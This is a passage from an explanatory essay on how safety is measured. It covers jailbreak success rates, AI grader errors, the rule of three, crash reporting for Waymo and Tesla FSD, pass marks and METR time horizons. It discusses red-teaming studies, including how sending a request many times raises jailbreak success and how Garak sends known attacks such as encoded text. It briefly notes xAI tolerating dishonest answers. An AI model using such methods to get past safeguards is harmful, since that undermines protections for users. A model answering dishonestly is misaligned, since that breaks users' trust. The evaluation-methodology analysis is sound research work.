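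Chouldechova and colleagues then measured the effect of repetition directly by testing two Llama 2 models under 49 settings that make answers more or less varied. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 responses rose as the answers became more varied. More variation spread the risk more evenly over the requests, much like moving up the table above. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but more had some chance of success.

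An earlier study compared 17 jailbreaks, each given about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of one try with the unaltered request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the unaltered requests 50 tries, at a setting that makes answers vary widely, the baseline succeeded 83% of the time. They used a different grader, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%, so much of their apparent effectiveness probably came from the number of tries.

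The same study also has a validity problem. Its 160 "harmful" requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. They considered seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests may show only that the model answers reasonable questions.

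Grader errors can also make two equally safe systems score differently. In the paper's example, attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. If the grader catches 90% of the real successes against one system but wrongly flags 30% of its harmless answers, the measured success rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the other system, the measured rate is 46%.

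These experiments used old models and at most 160 requests, so the 83% is weak evidence about the models people use now. The arithmetic applies to any model, though, and usually nobody can correct a bad comparison afterwards unless the testers saved every response. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt testing meant only to find examples of bad behaviour, since a single success proves the behaviour is possible.

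### What zero failures shows

A test with no failures doesn't show a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. Zero failures in 300 attempts is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. A developer needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000.

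The attempts have to be independent here too. Suppose one request in 100 always gets a harmful answer. A test of 300 different requests, chosen at random, would miss the problem about 5% of the time. A test that sends three randomly chosen requests 100 times each also has 300 attempts, but it would miss the problem 97% of the time because it covers only three different requests.

### Disengagements in California

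Companies that test automated cars on public roads face the same choices, and their usual unit is the mile. For years the best-known figure was miles per *disengagement* in California. The state counted a disengagement when the automated system detected a failure in its own technology and switched off, or when safe operation required the test driver to take over.

The second half of that definition requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose two companies with identical cars and driving each test for 10,000 miles, and drivers at each company take over 20 times. One company reports all 20, or one disengagement every 500 miles. The other replays each case in simulation, concludes that only two takeovers were necessary, and reports one every 5,000 miles, which makes it look ten times better. A company could also improve its figure by testing on quiet roads, or by telling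 drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make the testing more dangerous.

The figures also left out much of the driving that mattered to the public. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles*, companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under deployment permits, which cover commercial service. If a company moved its most mature cars into service, the reports would no longer include those cars' miles, and its published rate could get worse while its technology improved.

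The DMV, the state's vehicle regulator, proposed to replace disengagement reports with other measures, including the notices that police issue when an automated car breaks a traffic law. It approved new rules on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The new reporting focuses on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*). These events depend less on a driver's opinion, but they still need interpretation, because braking hard for a child and braking hard for a shadow can produce the same reading.

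### Which crashes companies must report

Crash counts also depend on how minor an impact can be and still count, though crashes seem easier to count than disengagements. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance systems. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. A car can be involved without touching anything if it contributed to someone else's crash. A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the impact or during the crash.

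Companies must report the more serious crashes within five days. These are crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deploys. For fully automated systems, crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow also count. The deadline used to be one day, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

The amendment also changed which minor crashes count. Before June 2025, companies with automated cars had to report crashes with any amount of property damage. Now they must report a minor crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. If another driver taps a stationary robotaxi from behind and causes $400 of damage, the crash no longer counts, but it would if the robotaxi had tapped the other car. Part of any fall in reported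 crashes after June 2025 will therefore come from the rule change.

Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) objected that the amendment dropped some reporting and did little about companies that fail to report crashes. Companies also do not have to report how many miles they drive, and only Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a crash rate for the other companies. NHTSA has said that a future rule may require companies to report fleet sizes and miles travelled, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*.

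Even with the mileage, federal reports are not directly comparable to the records on human drivers, which come mostly from the police. People generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and about half of all crashes go unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, tried to correct for this. They read the companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, only 22% met that standard.

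Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The comparison probably slightly understates Waymo's advantage, because it counts every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported but only the human crashes that drivers did report. But it relies on hand-coded judgements, and Teoh and colleagues call the method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

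### Waymo's figures and its human baseline

Waymo mostly avoids the problem of minor bumps by focusing on crashes that cause an injury or deploy an airbag, which it considers more relevant to safety and easier to identify in both sets of records. Of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle collisions it reported to NHTSA, 41% changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Its figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

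| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These rates imply about 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles. Under the federal definition, Waymo's cars had 797 crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Both figures can be right because they count different crashes, so a supporter of robotaxis could quote the first and an opponent the second.

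Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the cities where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also excludes crashes in which its own car was legally parked or made no contact, because police data would not count such a car either. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% of these crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report.

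Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, down from 82%. The other three rows include no such adjustment. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate of unreported crashes may not suit every city and that no perfect comparison exists.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on few events, since Waymo's figures imply about 3 such crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. The overall difference is large, but the results for single cities are weaker. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, which it reports as a 100% reduction in each. It had driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles, so by the rule of three its true rate there could be up to about 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it had driven only 8.6 million miles, which raises the upper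 limit to about 0.35. That is above the human rate of 0.22, so the absence of serious crashes does not yet show that Waymo is safer there.

Waymo's measured safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the type of crash and the benchmark. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, its largest reduction in injury crashes in any city, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and different types of crash, but neither alone measures how much safer Waymo is overall.

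Critics object to the comparison with an average human driver. As Infobae reports, the average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so some of the difference may reflect automatic emergency braking and costly sensors. This objection is fair if the claim is that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. It matters less to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, since their trips would replace ordinary trips by ordinary drivers. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, also warns that such dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents, and the table does not count cases where a robotaxi blocks a street for an hour.

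### Tesla's figures and its human baseline

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, requires a human driver to watch the road, so its crash rate measures the person and the software together. Tesla counts a collision as major mostly when an airbag or similar single-use safety device deploys in its own car. According to Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique of the company's November 2025 report, Tesla attributes the crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla says it chose five seconds to allow drivers time to notice a hazard and take control.

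Koopman objects that drivers can take much longer than Tesla's window to respond to a surprise, and points out that NHTSA's window is 30 seconds. If FSD makes a mistake, the driver takes over, and the car crashes eight seconds later, NHTSA counts the crash but Tesla doesn't. A longer window would also include some crashes that FSD had nothing to do with, so neither window is neutral. Tesla could publish the crash rate for both.

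The choice of baseline has a larger effect. In the figures that Koopman examined, cars using FSD travelled 8.9 million miles per major collision, compared with a US average of 1.5 million, which makes FSD look 5.9 times safer. But Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, travelled 5 million miles per collision, and compared with them FSD looks only 1.8 times safer. The average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks such features, so the larger ratio mostly reflects the benefit of a newer car. The smaller ratio is more relevant to an owner deciding whether to switch FSD on.

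*Article 39*, Tesla's evidence for European regulators, gives both kinds of baseline. On main city roads, Teslas using FSD had major collisions 90% less often than Teslas driven by hand without active safety features, and 69% less often than those driven by hand with them. On local roads, the figures were 71% and 40%.

Even the better baseline does not compare identical driving, because people choose when to use FSD. Tesla separates its results by road type but states that it cannot control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation across its whole fleet, so it describes the results as associations, not proof of cause. Road type alone can make a big difference. Tesla's November 2025 US baseline was one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. At those rates, a person who does 80% of their driving on highways would have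 46% fewer collisions per mile than an equally good driver who does 20% there.

Koopman also argues that Tesla undercounts crashes. The most violent ones can destroy the equipment that reports them, and Tesla leaves out crashes in which a car needs towing but no airbag deploys, although the human baseline includes them. He concludes that a fair comparison might find FSD either safer or more dangerous than driving by hand. This may be too sceptical about the later figures, because the same kinds of crashes should also be missing from the count for Teslas driven by hand. However, drivers switching to FSD in easier conditions could still explain some of the difference.

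In early 2026 Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD in the US and Canada, or 0.19 per million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Waymo has two rates to compare this with, but neither comparison is sound, because Tesla's miles include highways and its cars have a human who can step in, while Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel. The result also depends on which crashes are counted. Tesla's rate is lower than Waymo's 0.29 for crashes that deployed an airbag in any vehicle, but nearly four times Waymo's 0.05 for crashes that deployed one in the Waymo vehicle. The second rate is the closer match because Tesla's sensors mainly record what happens in its own car.

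## Judging each case and setting the pass mark

Counting crashes or calculating an attack success rate requires someone to judge individual cases first. Suppose an AI grader scores a chatbot's answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The tester counts scores of 4 and 5 as failures, and the developer will release the chatbot if fewer than 2% of its answers fail. Here, 4 is the cut-off for each answer, and 2% is the pass mark for the whole test.

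People often call both the cut-off and the pass mark "the threshold", but changing them has different effects. If the tester raises the cut-off to 5, the failure rate falls. If the developer raises the pass mark to 3%, the failure rate stays the same and only the verdict can change. A reader would probably notice a change to the pass mark more easily, because raising the cut-off just produces a lower failure rate.

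### How grader errors change a failure rate

A grader can miss a real failure or flag a harmless answer. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Together they determine the rate that the tester sees:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers are harmful, a true rate of 1%. A grader with a sensitivity of 90% catches 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless answers. The tester counts 288 failures and reports a failure rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flagged answers are harmless.

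This grader would look good in most checks. It would be right 94% of the time on a set of answers that was half harmful and half harmless. It does badly here because harmless answers outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms. It would also hide most of an improvement. If the developer cut the true rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.1%, the observed rate would only fall from 2.9% to 2.1%.

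Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The figures in this table are invented, and the true rate is 1% in every row.

| Scores counted as failures | Harmful answers caught (of 100) | Harmless answers flagged (of 9,900) | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 98 | 990 | 10.9% |
| 4 and 5 | 90 | 198 | 2.9% |
| 5 only | 60 | 20 | 0.8% |

The strictest cut-off gives the most accurate rate, but only because its 40 misses roughly cancel its 20 false alarms. A developer who wants to find harmful answers and fix their causes would do better with one of the other two cut-offs, if someone has time to read all the flagged answers.

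Real graders differ in this way too. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, compared two AI graders with human judges. Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe text, flagged many harmless answers. A GPT model had far fewer false alarms but agreed less with people overall. AI graders also seem worse at rating severity than at judging whether an answer is safe. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), people labelled 100 answers in each language tested, and the AI grader matched their labels better on safe versus unsafe than on a five-point severity scale.

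### Correcting for grader errors

If the tester knows both error rates, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, this is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI graders. The tester has people label a *calibration set* of answers, uses their labels to estimate the grader's two error rates, and publishes the corrected rate with a confidence interval.

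The correction is unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose people check 500 harmless answers and find that the grader flagged 10 of them. The best estimate of the false positive rate is 2%, but the data are compatible with anything from about 1.1% to 3.6%. A false positive rate of 1.1% gives a corrected failure rate of 2.0%, while 3.6% gives −0.8%, which is impossible. Even after 500 checks by hand, the tester knows only that the true failure rate is probably between zero and 2%. If the true failure rate were 30%, the same uncertainty would hardly matter, because the corrected figure would range from 28.7% to 30.7%.

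Sensitivity is also difficult to estimate, in this case because real failures are rare. A random sample of 500 answers would contain only about five, too few to reliably estimate what share a grader catches. The tester can add known failures to the calibration set, but those may be more obvious than the ones that occur in use.

If a weak grader has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies any error in the numerator by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence intervals can widen sharply in such cases. If the two rates are equal, the grader is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero, which is why *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists better-than-chance grading as one of its assumptions.

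*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, applied the correction to real data. GPT-5.4 judged whether the two reviewer comments in each of 65,704 pairs made similar points. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others. The researchers recalculated the result 10,000 times, randomly varying the data and error rates, so their interval reflects uncertainty about the grader as well as the sample. This is good practice, but 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from 1% to 9%, so a safety tester with a calibration set of that size could not measure a failure rate of 1%.

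The study also had to assume that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same across all the pairs. Testers make a similar assumption when they calibrate a grader on one model's answers and then use it on another's. If the assumption is false, equally safe systems can get different measured rates, as in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, where two such systems got 60% and 46%. Anyone who compares an old model with a new one should therefore check the grader against human judgments of both models' answers.

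### Changing only the grader

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of grader affects reported results. They used Garak, a popular open-source program that sends known attacks to a model and reports how many succeed. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models (Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini) and collected about 23,000 answers. They graded every answer twice, once with Garak's own graders and once with Grok-4.1. Garak's graders mostly follow simple rules, such as searching for phrases that signal a refusal, while Grok-4.1 was given a general description of what counts as a successful attack. Because both graded the same answers, any difference in the results came from the grading.

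The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of answers in six of those. Disagreement ranged from about 1% of answers in the most stable category to 97% in the least stable.

To judge whether Garak's graders or Grok-4.1 was more accurate, the researchers had GPT-5.2 grade the answers again, using a more structured set of checks and without seeing the earlier labels. Across the 22 unstable categories, Garak's graders matched GPT-5.2 on 72% of answers and Grok-4.1 matched it on 89%. For attacks that ask for malware, the figures were 21% and 95%. In the "misleading" category, Garak's grader matched GPT-5.2 on only 2% of answers and gave the opposite verdict on the rest.

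However, Garak's simple rules did better than Grok-4.1 in four of the 22 categories. In the "leak replay" category, the rules agreed with GPT-5.2 on 88% of answers, while Grok-4.1 agreed with it on 79%. The most accurate combination kept some of the simple rules and replaced 17 graders. A majority vote among three AI graders did slightly worse than Grok-4.1 alone.

The paper's best-known figure is that an attack success rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. Erez and colleagues calculated this range rather than observing it. They took the share of answers on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, then added it to the measured rate and subtracted it to get the two ends of the range. The true error could be much smaller, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. A grader that wrongly flags 15 answers in 100 and misses 15 others disagrees with the reference on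 30, yet reports the right rate. But the range is based only on disagreement between the two AI graders, so it leaves out the errors of Garak's own rules, which were larger on average.

The reference grader, GPT-5.2, also made mistakes. Erez labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged ten answers and missed four successful attacks. Some of its false alarms involved attacks hidden in encoded text, where it treated a partial decoding as a complete one. A better grader would not fully solve this, because someone still has to decide whether a partial decoding counts as a failure.

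### AI graders and human judges

Several recent studies have compared AI graders with people, and most report good agreement. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how the tense and language of a request affect safety, two experts labelled 270 answers, and an AI grader matched their labels on 234 (86.7%). The paper reports a false positive rate of 3.7% for the grader and concludes that it is rarely too strict.

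But that figure is 10 false alarms divided by all 270 answers. The other published numbers imply that only about 75 of the answers were harmless, so the grader wrongly flagged about 13% of those. It also missed 26 of about 195 harmful answers, or about 13%. If a chatbot's true failure rate were 1%, a grader with these error rates would report about 14%.

The paper treats its attack success rates as lower bounds because the grader missed more harmful answers than it wrongly flagged harmless ones. This is right for the 270 answers, of which about 72% were harmful. If both error rates are 13%, however, the grader will overstate the failure rate whenever fewer than half the answers are harmful. The same grader could therefore make a model that usually fails look safer than it is, and a model that rarely fails look more dangerous.

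Similar totals can also hide differences between graders. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), the totals from people and GPT-4o were fairly close: people judged 136 of 300 answers unsafe, and GPT-4o judged 150 unsafe. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 also graded about 3,150 answers in ten languages, and their overall shares of unsafe answers differed by less than two percentage points. But GPT-4o judged 34 of the Korean answers unsafe (10.8%), while Claude judged 49 unsafe (15.6%). If the pass mark for Korean had been at most 12% unsafe, the answers would have passed under GPT-4o's grading and failed under Claude's.

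Human graders also disagree with one another. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two AI graders with three people on 80 samples of models' reasoning and final answers. For final answers, the average correlation was 0.82 between an AI grader and a person, and 0.78 between two people. This is a good reason to use AI graders for work that would otherwise need thousands of hours of human labelling. It is weaker evidence that they can measure rare failures, because the researchers balanced the sample across types of failure, and 80 cases are too few to estimate a false positive rate of 1% or 2% precisely.

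### Where a pass mark comes from

Once the tester has measured a failure rate, someone has to decide how high it may be. One approach is to start from a tolerable amount of harm. If a company expects a million harmful requests a year and will accept at most 100 fully usable answers, its pass mark is 0.01%. This relies on a forecast of harmful requests and on somebody's view that 100 is acceptable. If harmful requests grow tenfold, the pass mark has to fall to 0.001% to keep the limit at 100 answers.

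Another approach is to compare the system with people, as Waymo does when it compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. Most people can understand a standard like "safer than a human driver". But the standard depends on which humans are chosen, as the previous section's dispute over average and attentive drivers shows. Some AI systems, such as one that answers a million people a day, also have no obvious human equivalent.

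A pass mark can also be based on what existing systems achieve. On xAI's HackerBench, for example, if models were allowed to help with at most 10% of harmful or dual-use requests, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail and Grok 4.6 would pass. But a 10% failure rate is not safe just because one model can meet it. Other pass marks have no obvious basis, such as the limit of one dishonest answer in two that xAI set for its models.

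Aviation combines two of these approaches. European and American regulators expect any single system failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The European guidance, AMC 25.1309, bases this figure on the record of past airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a target of one in 10 million flight hours for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the target by 100. The 100 was a round number, but the guidance states the assumption openly, so engineers can challenge it.

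### Estimates and confidence limits

A test covers only a sample of what a system will do, so the observed rate differs from the true rate by chance even if the grader is perfect. If an assistant gives 10 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, the observed rate, or *point estimate*, is 1%. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true rates compatible with the result, runs from 0.5% to 1.8%.

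If the pass mark is 1.5%, the assistant passes when judged on its point estimate but fails if the upper end of the interval has to be below the mark. The table shows how a safer and a more dangerous assistant, each tested on 1,000 requests, would do under each rule.

| Rule for passing | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 1% passes | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 2% passes |
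|---|---|---|
| Point estimate below 1.5% | 92% | 10% |
| Upper confidence limit below 1.5% | 22% | Less than 0.1% |

Under the first rule, one in ten of the more dangerous assistants passes. The second rule allows at most seven failures, so it rejects nearly all of the more dangerous assistants but also most of the safer ones. A larger test reduces both kinds of mistake. With 10,000 requests, the safer assistant would pass the stricter rule more than 99% of the time, and the more dangerous one would almost never pass.

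The tester also chooses the confidence level. If the tester only wants to be 95% sure that the true rate is no higher than the upper limit, that limit is about 1.7% for 10 failures in 1,000, instead of 1.8%. With a pass mark of 1.75%, the system would pass under the 1.7% limit and fail under the 1.8% one.

These intervals also assume that the grader makes no mistakes. A grader with a false positive rate of 2% would flag about 20 of 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, so even an assistant that never failed would probably miss a pass mark that allowed a failure rate of at most 1.5%. Its developer might try to reduce harmful answers, but this wouldn't help because the assistant gave none.

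### The burden of proof

The choice between a point estimate and an upper limit partly determines who has the burden of proof. One possible rule blocks a release only if the evidence shows that the system is dangerous, meaning that the whole interval for the failure rate is above the pass mark. The opposite rule blocks a release unless the evidence shows that the system is safe, meaning that the whole interval is below the pass mark. With 10 failures in 1,000 and a pass mark of 1.5%, the interval from 0.5% to 1.8% includes the pass mark, so the first rule allows the release and the second blocks it.

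The two rules also give developers different incentives to test. A developer that tests 50 requests and finds one failure gets an interval from about 0.4% to 10%. If a regulator has to show that the system is dangerous, the developer can release it, and more testing could only put the release at risk. If the developer has to show that the system is safe, it has a reason to test more, at least if it believes the system is safe.

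Requiring proof of safety has a serious drawback when the pass mark is a very low failure rate. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three million attempts without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million. Few tests are that large, and the attempts would also have to resemble real use. Strictly applied, the requirement would stop almost every release, including those of very safe systems, unless the developer could offer other evidence, such as a safeguard that works even when the model fails.

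It makes sense for the burden of proof to depend on how serious the possible harm is. A company can release a chatbot that sometimes gives rude answers and fix it later. A later fix would not undo the harm if the model had helped someone build a biological weapon, so requiring evidence of safety before release is more reasonable in that case, even though it will delay some harmless models. OpenAI has taken this approach in some decisions, adding safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous level of ability.

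### All-or-nothing scoring and sudden change

A pass mark turns a gradual change in a score into an abrupt change from fail to pass. All-or-nothing scoring can make the score itself change abruptly too. The earlier calculation for a task with 20 criteria also applies to a task with 20 independent steps, where small gains in the reliability of each step make a large difference to the chance of completing the whole task.

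| Success on each step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

As its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, the model goes from failing most tasks to completing most of them. This can seem sudden because the success rate rises by only four points, but the error rate falls fivefold, from 5% to 1%, which is a big improvement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave some support to this picture of long tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where it wrote that AI agents seemed to struggle more with linking many actions together than with the single steps. The assumption that steps succeed or fail independently is only approximate, though, since an agent that checks its work can recover from a mistake, and one that misunderstands the task may get every later step wrong.

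In 2023, many believed that large language models acquired some abilities abruptly as they grew. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argued that the scoring method often produced the jump. GPT-3's arithmetic seemed to improve suddenly with model size when they counted only fully correct answers, but improved smoothly when they gave credit for close ones. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that gave no partial credit.

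Jason Wei, who led the best-known paper on sudden abilities, objected that for many tasks people want an exactly right answer, and that partial credit for a wrong sum is arbitrary. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model became good enough at predicting text, even under smoother scoring. So the scoring rule explains some of the jumps but perhaps not all of them. Wei's point is important for safety decisions because, if only a complete set of instructions is dangerous, the danger may arrive quickly. A smoother score can still give warning before that happens.

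A single pass mark can hide improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks that take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If OpenAI had recorded only whether the agents succeeded at least half the time, all four results would have been fails.

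### METR's time horizons

METR reports its best-known measure, the *time horizon*, at a chosen success level. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the institute mostly pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

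A model's 50% and 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which it is expected to succeed half the time and four times in five, can differ greatly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both figures come from one curve fitted to the same results. A headline could therefore say that the model handles half a day's work or half an hour's, depending on the success rate chosen.

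The level can even affect which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, compared with 5 hours 50 minutes for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 80%, Gemini was ahead, with 1 hour 30 minutes to Opus's 1 hour 10 minutes. But these rankings are uncertain. According to Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for Opus's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, which includes Gemini's figure.

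A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original analysis. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The model may therefore be reliable or useless for a user's particular task, and the user can't tell which from the horizon.

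METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. A curve of the kind METR uses, in which the odds of success fall as a power of task length, gives a rough estimate. The odds are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon, 4 to 1 at 80% and 99 to 1 at 99%. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% horizon of 27 minutes therefore imply a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds.

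METR (2026) later enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and corrected a mistake in its analysis. After these changes, the same model's horizons were 5 hours 20 minutes at 50% and 42 minutes at 80%. With these numbers, the calculation gives a 99% horizon of about 23 seconds, more than three times the earlier estimate. Neither 99% estimate is very reliable, because both extend the curve far beyond the results used to fit it.

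The shape of the curve is also open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This particularly affects the 80% horizon, which for many models fell in or near this 2-to-30-minute range, where a slight gain in ability can lengthen the horizon a lot.

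METR's measure is more dependable as a record of change over time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, although the horizons themselves could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons are also growing very quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

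The choice of tasks matters as much as the success level. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that at 80% success, the time horizon estimated from METR's chart was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. He concludes that such charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Part of the gap probably comes from grading. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. A program may accept code that passes its tests even if no colleague would want to use it.

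A 50% horizon is a reasonable guide for someone who plans to check an agent's work, since a failed attempt does little harm. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the 80% horizon or something stricter. Even 50% may be too high a threshold for judging whether a model could help with a serious crime. An attacker who can try ten times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, may be content with a 10% chance of success on each. On the curve for Opus 4.5, the 10% horizon would be more than 100 hours, which is far outside the range METR can measure. Still, a safety test that requires 50% success on a dangerous task could miss a model that is already useful to such an attacker.

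## How organisations respond to a pass mark

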